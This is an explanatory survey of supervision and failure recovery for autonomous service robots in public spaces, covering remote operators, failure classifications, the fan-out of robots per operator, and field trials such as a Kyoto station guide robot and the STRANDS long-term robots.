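# Supervision and recovery design for autonomous service robots in public spaces

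## How a robot working among the public is supervised

A service robot does useful work for people or equipment outside industrial production. When it works in a street, shop or station, people have to supervise it, which means watching it, helping it past obstacles and fetching it when it breaks down. Recovery is the part of supervision that brings the robot from a failure or blockage back to its task, or out of people's way.

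The definition follows the robotics vocabulary of ISO (2021), the international standards body, which distinguishes service robots from the industrial robots that automate production. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association, adds in *Definition Service Robots 2026* (2026) that mobility alone does not determine the class, so a wheeled robot can be either. According to the IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), manufacturers shipped almost 250,000 service robots for professional use in 2025. Transport and logistics robots made up 47% of them, ahead of hospitality robots (mostly guides, information points and telepresence machines) and cleaning robots. The total includes robots that move materials inside businesses, away from the public.

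Service robots in public places include guide robots that answer questions in stations, floor scrubbers in airports, knee-high delivery robots on pavements and security robots that patrol shopping malls. Robotaxis, cars that carry passengers with no driver, are a borderline case because they do service work but fall under road-vehicle rules. They also have the fullest public record of remote supervision, because police, fire departments and city agencies document what happens when one stops in the wrong place.

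### Why a public place is harder than a factory

Operators on a shopping street, unlike those in a factory, cannot fence off a robot or train everyone near it. In *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public*, Liang, Babel and colleagues (2026) pooled 42 years of experience with robots in public places. They note that many of the people a robot meets there merely share the space with it for a moment and never meant to deal with it. These people are bystanders, meaning they meet the robot without having chosen to use it. They have had no briefing, and some are children, some are looking at their phones, and a few are hostile to the robot. Bystanders have also not agreed to appear in its camera images, so Liang and colleagues advise researchers to put up data-protection signs and give people a way to have their recordings deleted.

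Crowds can also strain the hardware. At a university rotunda in 2025, one member of that team encountered more people than expected. The robot moved more than it had in any test, and a motor overheated.

The largest difference is that stopping a robot in public may not end the danger, as it usually does with a machine on a factory floor. A robot that cannot continue goes to a safe stop, a low-risk state that road-vehicle rules call a minimal risk condition. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) points out that a safe stop in a street assumes everyone else can adapt to a stationary vehicle. Its list of incidents includes a food delivery robot that blocked a fire truck at a Hollywood intersection in 2025, and several robotaxis in Austin that pulled over in severe weather, as designed, and partly blocked traffic, including a ramp. An otherwise harmless stop can also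 startle someone walking behind the robot.

### The people around the robot

The user is the person the robot serves, such as a diner waiting for a meal or a traveller asking about a platform. An operator watches or helps robots from a distance. An on-site attendant, whom researchers often call a "robot wrangler", works near the robot, sets it up, watches it and frees it when it gets stuck. In *Designing for Robot Wranglers*, Porfirio, McDermott and colleagues (2026) reviewed 36 papers that use the term and found that it also covers people who charge the robot, protect bystanders, explain the robot to onlookers and clean up after it. Some of those papers also apply the term to operators, and a few to bystanders who step in to help.

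A field crew supports these people by preparing the robots at a base and collecting those that cannot return. *CostNav* (2025) reproduces one delivery company's description of its routine, in which hub employees clean the robots, maintain them and run diagnostic tests every morning. Police, firefighters and ambulance crews also have a role, although they did not choose it.

Some of this work is hidden from the public. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), Cheon and Shin spent over 120 hours following delivery robots in two districts of Seoul. They found attendants walking behind the robots in casual clothes and face masks, with a controller in hand, and hiding in nearby buildings while customers collected their food. The attendants also drove the robots manually to their waiting positions each morning. One facility manager thought that an attendant following a robot meant it was a test day,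 which suggests that some runs were unaccompanied.

### Watching, advising and driving from a distance

A Seoul shopkeeper told Cheon and Shin that a parked bicycle often blocks the robot, "and it just waits until someone moves it". An operator in a control room could deal with that bicycle at three levels of involvement.

With remote monitoring, the operator receives the robot's status or camera images but does not direct it. If the screen shows that a robot has stood still for four minutes in front of a bicycle, the operator can telephone the shop or send an attendant. *Attune* (2026), a study of operators' attention, distinguishes continuous watching from management by exception, in which the operator looks only when an alert comes in. Continuous watching strains attention over long shifts. Management by exception fails whenever the software misses a problem.

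With remote assistance, the operator answers a question or suggests an action, and the robot still controls its own movement. For example, if a bicycle is in its way, the robot sends the operator an image of the bicycle and a possible path along the edge of the kerb. Once the operator approves the path, the robot drives it, and its sensors should still stop it if a pedestrian steps out.

In remote driving, often called teleoperation, the operator steers the robot. The operator backs it up, drives it round the bicycle and returns control to it on the far side. A video delay or dropped connection is a direct hazard during this manoeuvre, because the operator may be reacting to where the pedestrian was a moment ago.

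The distinction between advising a robot and controlling it matters for responsibility, and companies insist on it. Tandon and colleagues cite a robotaxi company that told US lawmakers its remote staff only advise the vehicle on request and do not "control, steer, or drive" it. They also note that the field has no settled terms for these arrangements, so a company's label is weak evidence of what its operators do. Whether operators advise or control also affects fan-out, the number of robots one operator can look after at once.

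### The supervision cycle

Under any supervision arrangement, handling a problem usually follows the same six steps, each of which can fail in its own way: detect the problem, reach a safe stop, ask for help or try a recovery, hand over, resume, and log what happened.

**Detect.** In 2019 a member of Porfirio's team ran two small humanoid robots at the front desk of a university building. A rare software defect would freeze a robot's conversation while its arms kept moving. One day the main attendant left for a meeting when nobody else was free, and returned to find a robot frozen and its joints overheating. No one could later establish when the defect had occurred. An alert would have helped only if the software could tell a frozen conversation from a quiet one.

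A robot's stop mechanism has to trigger when it should and at no other time. For a fundraising show, the same researcher and a colleague steered a humanoid robot on a stage about a metre high, and worried that it would roll off if the wireless link failed. They asked for a raised lip along the edge and wrote software that halted the base when its sensor detected a drop-off. A setting that was too sensitive would have frozen the robot mid-show, while one that was too lax would have let it roll into the audience. The remote driving lasted four and a half minutes, but rehearsal, coordination and the fail-safe took about ten hours. The robot never came near the edge, so the only evidence that the fail-safe worked comes from the tests beforehand.

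A robot can solve some problems itself and needs help with others. Honig and Oron-Gilad (2018), in *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, relay a scheme with four cases. The robot may have another way to carry out its existing plan, such as passing a bicycle on the other side; it may need a new plan, such as taking a different street; it may need somebody's help to continue; or it may be unable to continue at all. A robot that misjudges its case will keep retrying a manoeuvre that cannot work, or will call people about problems it could solve itself. Calls take up staff time, which designers tend to overlook. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026) observes that earlier studies rarely treat this time as a limited resource for which robots compete. Help from strangers is free but unreliable. Researchers cited in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026)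 have studied how willing people are to help robots stuck in snow.

A **handover** passes a decision or control from robot to person, or back. The person taking over usually starts without context and has to work out where the robot is, what it has already tried and who is in control now. This problem is worst for emergency services. Tandon and colleagues describe responders who make decisions in seconds but can override a robotaxi only through a remote operator or a manual procedure.

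**Resume.** San Francisco police pulled over a driverless car in 2022 for driving at night without headlights. When the officer walked away, the car moved forward a little, then stopped again with its hazard lights on. The people on the scene could not tell whether the stop was over. At the university front desk, the attendant let the robot's joints cool, rebooted it and put it back to work, knowing the defect remained. That was defensible where a failure only meant discarding some data, but it would not be for a robot that crosses roads.

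An **event log** is the time-stamped record of what the robot sensed, decided and did, and of any intervention, meaning any time a person helps, corrects, moves or stops the robot. Some laws require such a record for automated road vehicles. The front-desk team needed several days with sensor logs to find its defect, and might never have found it without them. Liang and colleagues say teams commonly lose a session or two of recordings because someone forgot to press record or a battery ran out.

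How independent a robot appears also depends on which interventions are logged. The usual measure is the autonomy share, the fraction of a robot's distance or time that passes without an intervention. If a robot covers two kilometres in an hour, and an operator drives it for 100 of those metres over twelve minutes, its autonomy share is 95% by distance and 80% by time. If an attendant also nudged the robot off a drain cover and nobody logged it, both figures are too high.

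### Kinds of failure

Much of this field uses the classification from Honig and Oron-Gilad's 2018 review. They define a failure as any loss of ability that makes the robot's behaviour depart from what is ideal, normal or correct, and they include behaviour that people only perceive as wrong. An error is a system state that can lead to a failure, and a fault is whatever caused that state. For example, poor light (fault) disrupts face recognition (error), and the robot ignores the person in front of it (failure).

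They then divide failures into technical failures, which come from the robot's hardware or software, and interaction failures, which come from its interactions with its surroundings, other machines and people.

| Type | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Hardware | A motor overheats |
| Technical | Software design | The robot greets people with "goodbye" |
| Technical | Communication between software modules | A sensor reading arrives too late to act on |
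| Technical | Processing | A program crashes, or waits for an event that never comes |
| Interaction | Environment or other agents | A parked bicycle blocks the pavement |
| Interaction | Breach of a social norm | The robot looks away from the person it is talking to |
| Interaction | Human slip | Someone means to do the right thing and presses the wrong button |
| Interaction | Human lapse | Someone forgets to switch the robot off |
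| Interaction | Human mistake | Someone carries out the wrong action, believing it right |
| Interaction | Deliberate violation | Someone steers the robot into a wall |

Each failure also has two separate severities, one for the robot's functioning and one for people's future acceptance of it. A delivery robot that stalls across a dropped kerb for five minutes still works almost as well as before, but the delay may finally turn a wheelchair user who had to wait against it.

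A real event can fit more than one row. The overheated motor in the rotunda, for example, was a hardware failure caused by a crowd. Of the 52 studies in the review behind the scheme, nearly all dealt with technical failures, a handful with breaches of social norms and none with human error. This is a serious gap for robots in public. *Using Online Customer Reviews to Classify, Predict, and Learn*, a later study with the same two researchers by Honig, Bartal and colleagues, sorted 10,072 reviews of household robots and added a third category, service failures. However, those reviews came from people who had bought the robot, so they lack accounts from bystanders.

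### Failures nobody foresaw

Honig and Oron-Gilad (2021) start *Expect the Unexpected* from the premise that no table of causes will be complete. They open with a security robot that ran over a child in a shopping mall in 2016 and kept going, a patrol robot that rolled into a fountain in 2017, and a delivery robot that had to be rescued from a pavement in 2020. They argue that better design will reduce such events, but that robots working among people with changing goals and habits will always meet situations their makers did not plan for. The people and organisations around the robot must therefore be able to handle the situations its software cannot.

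In the safety researcher David Woods's theory of graceful extensibility, every unit in a system, whether a robot, a user or a call centre, has a limited range of responses. When a surprise exhausts that range, the unit can cope only if others extend it by lending resources, changing priorities or permitting something unusual.

Honig and Oron-Gilad give the example of Maggie, aged 85, whose robot is carrying her shopping through a mall when a sensor fails. The robot's self-diagnosis finds nothing wrong. If Maggie can turn only to the manufacturer, she has to wait for customer service. If the manufacturer has also made arrangements with the mall, a security guard can move her bags to a trolley and store the robot until a technician comes. Her daughter could also collect them both, but only if the robot is light enough to lift into a car, so social arrangements can create engineering requirements.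 Honig and Oron-Gilad also recommend that robots show bystanders whom to contact, and that companies track how long problems take to solve, since lengthening times suggest that problems are arising faster than people can deal with them.

Maggie is imaginary, and the 2021 paper tests none of its recommendations. It acknowledges that encouraging calls will bring more of them, and that the money could have gone into preventing failures. The Seoul fieldwork raises a harder objection, which is that the people around a robot have their own work to do. Shop staff there load the robots, split orders that do not fit and summon a second robot through an "SOS" button. If they open the lid late, the app keeps beeping and the shop gets an automated call. One of them told Cheon and Shin, "I'm alone at the counter and can't keep up."

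## Guide robots in a Japanese station and shopping arcade that call an operator

A robot saves no labour if it needs its own operator to watch it all day. Shiomi, Sakamoto and colleagues in Kyoto therefore built a guide robot that ran by itself and called an operator only when its software detected trouble. *Field Trial of a Networked Robot at a Train Station* describes their six-day test at a terminal station on a commuter line, first presented in 2008. They counted the calls the robot made and the calls it should have made but didn't, and measured the operator's working time.

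The robot, Robovie, was a wheeled humanoid 1.2 metres tall. It stood near the bottom of a stairway from the platform and could give directions to 38 nearby places. Pressure sensors covered a floor area of four by eight metres and located visitors with an average error under 21 centimetres, so the robot could approach someone and point the right way. Six ceiling cameras showed the operator the scene.

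### Three layers of control

The reactive layer handled safety and reflexes. It stopped the robot when something touched the bumper or a motor overloaded, and it moved the robot's eyes when someone touched it. These responses were simple enough to work anywhere without updates.

The behavioural layer contained the robot's routines, such as greeting a visitor, offering a handshake, making small talk and giving directions. The robot used a set of 1,311 rules to choose its next routine based on what had just happened. If the floor sensors detected a person, the robot approached, said hello and offered directions. If it heard no answer, it offered again.

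The reflective layer consisted of an operator, who interpreted what visitors said, and developers, who added new behaviours afterwards. For example, visitors kept asking the way to vending machines that were in plain sight a few metres away, so the developers wrote directions for the robot to give during the trial. The robot ran without this layer for part of the trial.

When the robot called, a sphere on the operator's screen turned red. The operator listened through the robot's microphone and clicked on a routine such as "guide to the bus stop", and the robot spoke the directions and pointed. This was remote assistance, because the robot still worked out its own movements. The operator could also set wheel speeds and joint positions but, because of the delay, rarely did. Once the visitor left, the robot resumed running by itself.

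### What triggered a call

Shiomi and colleagues gave the robot six triggers. The first three came from its sensors and speech recogniser, and the other three from the order in which it had run its routines.

| Trigger | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| A motor overloads | Something is blocking an arm or a wheel |
| A touch sensor reacts for more than five seconds | Someone is holding or leaning on the robot |
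| The visitor says "I don't understand", "That's not right" or "That isn't what I asked" | The robot gave a wrong or unclear answer |
| The robot offers directions twice and hears nothing | The visitor is not interested, or the recogniser missed the reply |
| The robot carries out more than ten behaviours without giving directions | The visitor is playing with the robot or ignoring its prompts |
| The robot gives directions three or more times in a row | The visitor is very interested, or the directions keep failing |

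The team added the last three triggers because people who get a poor answer from a robot mostly leave without complaining. However, harmless behaviour can also set off these triggers. Many children, for instance, stood silently in front of the robot for more than ten seconds. In some of those cases, the silence triggered a call to the operator, who had the robot repeat its offer.

### What the operator added

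The trial alternated between periods when the robot worked alone and periods when it could call an operator. It gave correct directions to 29.9% of 77 visitors when alone and to 68.1% of 91 visitors with an operator on call. Visitors also rated its explanations, understanding and naturalness higher when an operator was on call. Safety ratings did not differ, and the robot hit nobody, even with more than 15 people around it. The measure of success was lenient, since one correct answer was enough however many places a visitor asked about.

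When the robot worked without an operator, most failures came from speech recognition. The robot detected 1,571 utterances and recognised 334 of them correctly, or 21.3%. In the laboratory, the same software had recognised over 90% of words at a similar noise level. The drop is smaller than these figures suggest, because a whole utterance is harder to get right than a single word, but it is still large. The recogniser had a dictionary of about 100 words and a few sentence patterns. It could handle "Would you tell me the route to Kyoto?" but had trouble with "Tell me how to go to Kyoto". Only 51.3% of what visitors said fitted the patterns, and the robot misrecognised much of that because of loud children, quiet speakers and changing noise.

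To test the call mechanism, the team counted a visitor as needing help if they looked at the robot in silence for 10 seconds after it had spoken, or asked for directions twice. The robot called the operator within 10 seconds in 37.6% of the 85 such situations, within 20 seconds in 72%, and before the visitor left in 84.7%. The 10-second figure matters most for commuters, who may not wait 20 seconds in front of a silent robot.

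The robot made false calls in only 23 of the 490 situations that needed no operator. Those 490 appear to include moments when nobody had stood on the sensor floor for over three seconds. Only 91 visitors took part in this half of the trial, so these empty moments probably make up most of the 490. The low rate is therefore weak evidence of how often the robot would call an operator during a conversation that was going well.

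Even with an operator available, the robot failed 31.9% of visitors. Most of them stopped talking to it before the operator took over. Others met a failure that no trigger could catch. The robot normally ended up calling the operator when the speech recogniser returned nothing usable, but if the recogniser mistook one phrase for another, the robot gave wrong directions without calling. A visitor who believed those directions would walk off without standing in silence or asking again, so the encounter would not be counted among the 85. The 84.7% figure therefore covers only failures that showed in the visitor's behaviour.

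*Analysis and Detection of Differences in Spoken User Behaviors* (2024) suggests a subtler trigger. People speak differently to an autonomous system than to one operated by a person, and software could use those differences to decide when to bring in an operator. This might detect a failing conversation sooner, but it would still miss visitors who are satisfied with a wrong answer.

### How much of the time the operator worked

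Shiomi and colleagues report that the operator had to control the robot for only 25% of the time, or 11,527 of 45,900 seconds. But the robot was idle for 25,822 of the 45,900 seconds. It spent the remaining 20,078 seconds with visitors, and the operator was in control for 57% of that time. Excluding idle time therefore lowers the share of time the robot ran autonomously from 75% to 43%.

The 25% figure is a fair measure of the operator's workload at a station where the robot met a visitor about every eight minutes. In a busier place the operator's share would be higher, rising towards 57% with a constant stream of visitors.

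The trial's rules account for part of that 57%. The operator kept control until the visitor left, even if one click had solved the problem, and many visitors lingered to see what else the robot could do. Shorter interventions would have lowered the figure but might also have lowered the success rate, because the team had already designed the system to limit the operator's time and thought an operator in control from the first greeting would have guided more people.

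### One operator, four robots

The Kyoto team expected that automating everything except language would eventually let a few operators look after hundreds of robots. The usual formula for estimating fan-out is:

fan-out = (time a robot can be left alone ÷ time it then needs attention) + 1

If a robot runs for six minutes and then needs the operator for two, the operator can give two minutes each to three other robots while it runs. The fan-out is therefore 6 ÷ 2 + 1 = 4, where the 1 counts the first robot.

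In the station, the fan-out is 34,373 ÷ 11,527 + 1, or about four, if idle time counts as time when the robot can be left alone. If every robot always has a visitor, the fan-out is 8,551 ÷ 11,527 + 1, or about 1.7, and one operator could not keep up with even two robots. Crandall and Cummings, in *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, treat team size as one of several linked questions, along with how much autonomy the robots should have and when it should change. A better recogniser would have raised the station's fan-out more than a faster operator would.

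The Kyoto laboratory also tried four robots per operator in practice. In *Simultaneous teleoperation of multiple social robots*, Glas, Kanda and colleagues (2008) had one operator control up to four robots that talked with people. Glas, Kanda and Ishiguro then took four mobile robots into a shopping arcade, where the operator had to handle both conversation and navigation.

A shopper who has asked a question expects an answer within seconds, whereas a robot that needs a new route can usually wait a little. The arcade system's priority model therefore combined conversations, which needed immediate attention, with navigation tasks, which the operator could schedule. Listening is a tighter limit than watching, because an operator can glance across four video images but cannot follow four conversations at once.

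Glas, Kanda and colleagues (2012), in *Teleoperation of Multiple Social Robots*, dealt with this by having the operator control one robot at a time while monitoring the others in the background. They also added proactive timing control, which adjusts the robots' behaviour so that their requests for help come one after another. This works because the conversations follow a pattern. A guide robot needs little help to say hello, but it is likely to need some just after it asks "Where are you going?" If the operator is busy with another visitor, the robot can make small talk before asking that question. They tested the system in simulations and in a laboratory experiment based on real encounters.

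A moving robot can also gain time by driving more slowly. In *Supervisory control of multiple social robots for navigation*, Zheng, Glas and colleagues (2013) found that people tolerate a slow robot better if it entertains them by talking on the way. They used this finding in software that adjusts the robots' behaviour in advance for a single operator, and tried the software in a shopping mall.

### Why visitors who wait lower the number

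The fan-out formula assumes that robots take turns. In the example above, four robots that each need the operator a quarter of the time fill the operator's whole day, but only if no two call at once. If they call at random, then while the operator is helping one robot, the chance that at least one of the other three also needs help is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. An operator with no spare time can never clear the backlog. The same problem arises in robotaxi fleets when many cars ask for help at once.

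A guide robot can lose its visitor while it waits for an operator, whereas a robot exploring an empty building loses only time. In *How many social robots can one operator control?*, Zheng, Glas and colleagues (2011) therefore proposed customer satisfaction as a measure of how well a team of robots and their operator performs. Before installing any robots in a mall, they modelled the operator's activity, calculated the fan-out (the number of robots one operator can control) and simulated the team's performance. By this measure, the right team size depends on how long customers are willing to wait, and it can be well below the number of robots that would keep the operator fully occupied.

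A later trial shows how often requests clash when an operator has only two conversations to manage. Sakai, Kawata and colleagues (2024) set up two booths at an Osaka aquarium for 13 days in November 2021 (*Simultaneous Dialogue Services Using Multiple Semiautonomous Robots in Multiple Locations*). In each booth, a pair of small robots asked visitors about their tastes, and then an operator spoke through one of the robots to recommend a souvenir. On 194 occasions, the operator finished one recommendation while the other booth was also occupied, and in 148 of these cases (76%) the operator managed to start the second recommendation. In the other 46, network faults or difficulty switching quickly enough prevented it. When the operator was unavailable, the robots made a scripted recommendation instead.

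To help with the handover, the two robots in each booth held a short conversation in front of the visitor before the operator spoke. For example, one might mention that the visitor liked white tigers and ask the other to suggest something suitable. This gave the operator more time and let them hear what had happened so far. But the gap between one conversation and the next was sometimes only nine seconds, which Sakai and colleagues thought was too short to take in a visitor's history.

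Visitors who heard from the operator were keener to buy and more willing to recommend the robots, but their direct ratings of satisfaction did not differ significantly. The comparison may overstate the operator's benefit, because the team switched a conversation to the scripted version if the operator had trouble managing it.

In the busiest hour, the two booths held 17 conversations. Each intervention took about 81 seconds from request to finish, so serving all 17 would have taken the operator 23 minutes. Four booths at the same pace would take 46 minutes, and requests would clash far more often. Sakai and colleagues suggest predicting the operator's limit with the Erlang C formula, which comes from telephone exchange planning. They did not measure the operators' fatigue.

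Giving the operator better information could shorten each intervention. In *Towards Remote Expert Supported Autonomous Assistant Robots in Shopping Environments*, Kleer, Feick and colleagues (2024) designed a screen for an expert who takes over when a customer asks a question such as which shoes go with the clothes already chosen. The screen shows the reason for the call, a summary and full transcript of the conversation, the robot's path through the shop, and live and recorded video. They would also restrict calls to questions about products, which would exclude general questions such as the diameter of the Earth. They have not yet tested the prototype in a working shop.

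### What language models have changed

The station robot could not handle ordinary rephrasing, a problem that language models have largely solved. *A Noise-Robust Turn-Taking System for Real-World Dialogue Robots* (Inoue, Okafuji and colleagues, 2025) describes a 30-centimetre guide robot that was placed in an Osaka shopping mall for two days in February 2025. A language model, GPT-4o mini, composed the robot's answers from a database about the mall, and no operator took part in the conversation.

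Station visitors had complained of long pauses, and Shiomi and colleagues had suggested filling them with the Japanese equivalent of "well...". Inoue and colleagues tested faster replies in the mall robot, using a model that predicts from the sound of a voice when someone is about to stop talking. This cut the average delay from 2.14 to 1.15 seconds, and visitors found the conversation smoother. It did not reduce the share who left partway, which was 11% with the slower system and 14% with the faster one. The study measured timing, behaviour and impressions but not whether the directions were right, so it has no figure to compare with the station's 29.9%.

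The strongest case for doing without an operator comes from a maritime museum in Genoa. *One Robot, Many Minds* (Garello, Cocchella and colleagues, 2025) reports that a humanoid guide took 34 people round an exhibition for 19 minutes on average, and no operator intervened. The language model could answer questions and send the robot to another part of the exhibition. A companion paper, *Next-Gen Museum Guides* (2025), explains that the software gives the model the robot's location, the areas already visited, facts about nearby works and the conversation so far, and updates this information as the robot moves.

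However, those 34 were paid volunteers who all spoke Italian. The team recruited them because many of the ordinary visitors the robot had approached in an earlier pilot were tired or spoke other languages. A public guide robot has to deal with such visitors.

Noise also remains a problem. *A Comparative Study of Human-operated and AI-driven Guidance* (Guo, Mochizuki and colleagues, 2025) reports on 277 short tours at the Osaka aquarium. An operator did the talking in 212 tours and the language model GPT-4o in the other 65. The team used the model less because speech recognition needed a quiet background. Visitors still preferred the operator, by 6.0 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale, although they reported similar engagement and interest.

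At the aquarium, the model handled the conversation and a person steered the robot through the crowd, the reverse of the station trial, where the robot moved by itself and a person interpreted speech. The operator also listened for mistakes and could pause the model to correct them. This catches the confident wrong answers that the station robot's triggers missed, but one person must listen to each robot throughout, so the fan-out returns to one.

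Speech recognition for noisy places has improved, at least in tests. In *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces*, Lala, Muthukumaran and colleagues (2026) measured a character error rate of about 7% in a laboratory with simulated noise, no worse than with a hand-held microphone. They then ran their robots for six days in a pavilion at the 2025 World Expo in Osaka, which about 7,300 people entered. They judged that the system understood most speech there, but privacy rules prevented them from collecting the data to measure it. The 7% cannot be used as an estimate for the pavilion, because the station recogniser performed far worse in the station than in the laboratory.

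The failures at the Expo were partly physical. Some visitors spoke too quietly, and others spoke to a second robot, which stayed silent because its microphone was not in use. The second robot was there to support the operator, who spoke through the first robot and could press a "Back me up" button to have a language model join in on the operator's side.

The need for an operator to interpret speech has therefore fallen, most clearly in quiet places and with willing visitors. Newer models have since surpassed those used in these trials, so today's robots should give better answers, but a better model does not help when the robot cannot hear the question. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of research on robots with language models, still describes partial human control as a practical safeguard against conversational breakdowns, inappropriate answers and physical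 risks.

### Whether to tell visitors about the operator

Shiomi and colleagues did not tell station visitors that a person might be listening. They doubted that telling them would have changed much, citing an experiment in which two-thirds of participants felt they were dealing with the robot itself even after learning about the operator. But they said visitors must know about the operator when a service uses personal information.

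*Questioning Wizard of Oz* (Nasir, Oppliger and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of telling people that a robot has a human operator. Twenty-nine adults played a board game with advice from a robot that a hidden person controlled. The robot told one group at the start that a person was controlling it, told another that it was fully autonomous, and told the third nothing. The groups rated the robot much the same, and its statement seemed to have no effect on whether they believed a person was in control. However, they differed in how willing they were to follow its suggestions, which matters for a robot that gives directions. With about ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference in the ratings.

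Privacy is a better reason for disclosure than any of these effects, because visitors who think only a machine is listening cannot decide whether to let a stranger hear the conversation. Kleer and colleagues suggest asking customers before passing their data to the remote expert, and perhaps blurring their faces or altering their voices. Asking at handover would lengthen a wait that already drove visitors away at the station. The station team could have disclosed the operator without adding to the wait by including a line on the posters they had already put up about the recording.

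## Robots left running for weeks in offices and a care home

The guide robots in Japan worked for hours at a time, mostly with an operator ready to take over a conversation. A robot that patrols a building for a month with nobody watching needs software that detects faults, frees it from obstacles and gets it back to its charger. STRANDS, a European research project, built such software for wheeled robots. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) reports four trials from 2014 and 2015. In the two office trials, run with the security company G4S, the robot looked for open fire doors and recorded how the objects on desks changed. In the other two, at a large care home in Vienna where some residents had severe dementia, it guided visitors, accompanied walking therapy and showed the daily menu and news on its screen.

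### How long a robot lasts

The project measured total system lifetime and autonomy percentage. Total system lifetime is how long a robot stays available for work before it has a failure it cannot recover from or needs expert help it did not request. Help that someone on site can easily give does not end the run. Autonomy percentage is the share of its permitted working time, usually office hours, that the robot spends on its tasks. Hawes and colleagues added this second measure because a robot that does nothing can easily last a long time.

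The autonomy share counts interventions, whereas time on the charger also lowers the autonomy percentage. A robot with an autonomy percentage of 51% may therefore have needed no help during the other 49%.

| | Care home 2014 | Office 2014 | Care home 2015 | Office 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest run | 7 days 3 h | 6 days 19 h | 15 days 6 h | 28 days |
| Number of runs | 18 | 18 | 5 | 2 |
| Total running time | 20 days 19 h | 21 days | 27 days 8 h | 35 days 3 h |
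| Distance | 27.9 km | 20.6 km | 23.4 km | 44.3 km |
| Autonomy percentage | 39% | 18% | 54% | 51% |

In 2014 the team aimed for 15 days of operation but managed seven, mostly because its own software crashed or locked up. For 2015 it wrote programs that could keep working when another was missing, restarted crashed programs automatically, and ran most programs only when a task needed them. The new target was 30 days, and the office robot lasted 28 before its motors stopped responding to commands. A firmware update later fixed the fault.

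Two of the seven runs in 2015 ended because of bugs in the team's software, and one ended when a decorator switched the robot off. The other four ended because of faults in other people's hardware or software; USB drivers, power cables and the network all caused trouble that year. Hawes and colleagues attribute none of the seven endings to a blocked route, although blocked routes were by far the most common problem. The robots could often get past an obstacle but could not recover from a broken computer part.

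### From a blocked path to a call for help

A STRANDS robot travels between fixed points on a map, and a monitor checks each leg of the journey. Suppose someone has pushed a chair into the gap between two desks:

1. The route planner finds no way through, and the monitor registers that the leg has failed.
2. The robot waits briefly and tries again, in case the obstacle was a person who has since moved on.
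3. It clears its short-term map of obstacles, which may still show somebody who walked past a minute ago.
4. It turns its upper camera backwards and reverses along the path it came by, to the last place where it could move freely.
5. It asks people nearby for help, on its screen and aloud, and repeats the request until it can move.

If nothing on the list works, the software reports the failure to the task scheduler, which may send the robot somewhere else. If the bumper hits something, the drive cuts off and the robot can only ask somebody to push it clear.

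*Sobi* (2021) describes a guide robot at Leibniz University Hannover that could also call remote supervisors for help. When waiting and reversing had both failed, the robot sent a list of supervisors an instant message containing a link. One of them opened the link and drove the robot using its cameras or, if it had lost its position, marked the correct place on the map. The others then received an all-clear. An intervention usually took less than a minute.

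Sobi patrolled one floor for 12 working days and covered 66.6 km. It waited and retried 194 times, reversed 41 times and asked for remote driving five times. When it lost its position, it first turned slowly to look for landmarks (76 times), then restarted its localisation software (12 times), then asked a supervisor for help (four times). It therefore asked for a person's help only nine times in total. Most of these requests came when a closed fire door or an obstacle blocked the way, or when the corridor no longer matched the map, for example because many doors that had been shut during mapping were open.

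In the two 2015 trials, the STRANDS robots made about 34 recovery attempts per kilometre, against five for Sobi. The settings probably explain much of the gap, since Sobi mostly drove along a hallway at a time when hygiene rules barred passers-by from touching it. Of the STRANDS robots' 1,700 attempts after a failed leg of a route, 707 succeeded, meaning that no new failure followed within a minute or a metre. After a bump, 177 of 325 attempts succeeded. Robots stuck on carpet ran their motors faster, which worked in 16 of 263 attempts. One blockage could produce a long string of failed attempts, so the 42% success rate after a failed leg is not the robot's chance of eventually getting free.

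A robot that recovers from a failure can still return to the same spot, so the STRANDS robots recorded how long each leg of a route took and whether it succeeded. The software used these records to estimate each leg's chance of success at a given time of day, and gave priority to quick, reliable routes. In the office, successful recoveries clustered near doors and desks, the places such a planner would learn to avoid. Hawes and colleagues do not report how many failures this prevented.

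Sobi also needed help four times without requesting it. Twice, the software never sent the signal to go and charge, and someone had to step in before the battery ran out. Once, a docking attempt failed and the robot shut itself down. The recovery system contributed to the fourth failure by restarting programs ten times in under three minutes, and the robot could not continue. If the system had limited restarts and then messaged a supervisor, this would have been an ordinary request for help.

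### Repeating a step before calling an expert

Waiting and reversing do little to help a robot that has failed to pick up a cup. In *Failure Recovery with Shared Autonomy* (2011), Sankaran, Pitzer and Osentoski designed a recovery layer for tasks made up of many actions. They use "shared autonomy" to mean that a person replaces part or all of one action and leaves the rest to the robot.

The designer lists the conditions each action requires. To grasp an object, for instance, the robot must have detected it, mapped the obstacles around it and emptied its gripper. If the grasp fails, the layer repeats these preparations and tries again. If the preparations also fail, it goes back to the most recent step that needs no preparation. The layer also tracks each action's recent failure rate. It retries an action repeatedly if the rate is low, retries once before calling an expert if the rate is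 moderate, and calls the expert immediately if the rate is high. The expert can outline the object in the camera image or steer the arm.

Sankaran and colleagues tested the layer on a two-armed robot, which moved an object on a table in 150 trials and fetched a drink from a refrigerator in 100. They report that the need for human intervention fell from 26% to 4% when moving the object and from 46% to 9% when fetching the drink.

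However, Sankaran and colleagues ran no trials without the layer. The 26% and 46% are the shares of trials that the layer rescued (39 and 46 trials), and they assume that each would otherwise have needed a person. An expert rescued another six and nine. If those were separate trials, the starting figures should be 30% and 55%, and the improvement was larger than reported. More seriously, the layer depends on other software to detect failures. It also cannot deal with hardware or battery faults, which helped to end the STRANDS runs.

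### Robots that plan to ask for help

The CoBots, four office robots at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, have no arms, so they cannot press lift buttons. Their software works out before each journey where the robot will need help, whereas delivery robots on pavements sometimes get unplanned help from strangers. *Symbiotic-Autonomous Service Robots for User-Requested Tasks in a Multi-Floor Building* (Veloso, Biswas and colleagues, 2012) describes how a CoBot takes a lift. The robot asks a person to press the call button, indicate on its touchscreen which of the two lifts has come, and hold the door. Inside, it asks them to press the button for its floor and tell it when they arrive. If they get the floor wrong, the robot detects this from a marker on the ceiling outside the lift and asks for another ride. After five minutes without help, it emails the research team.

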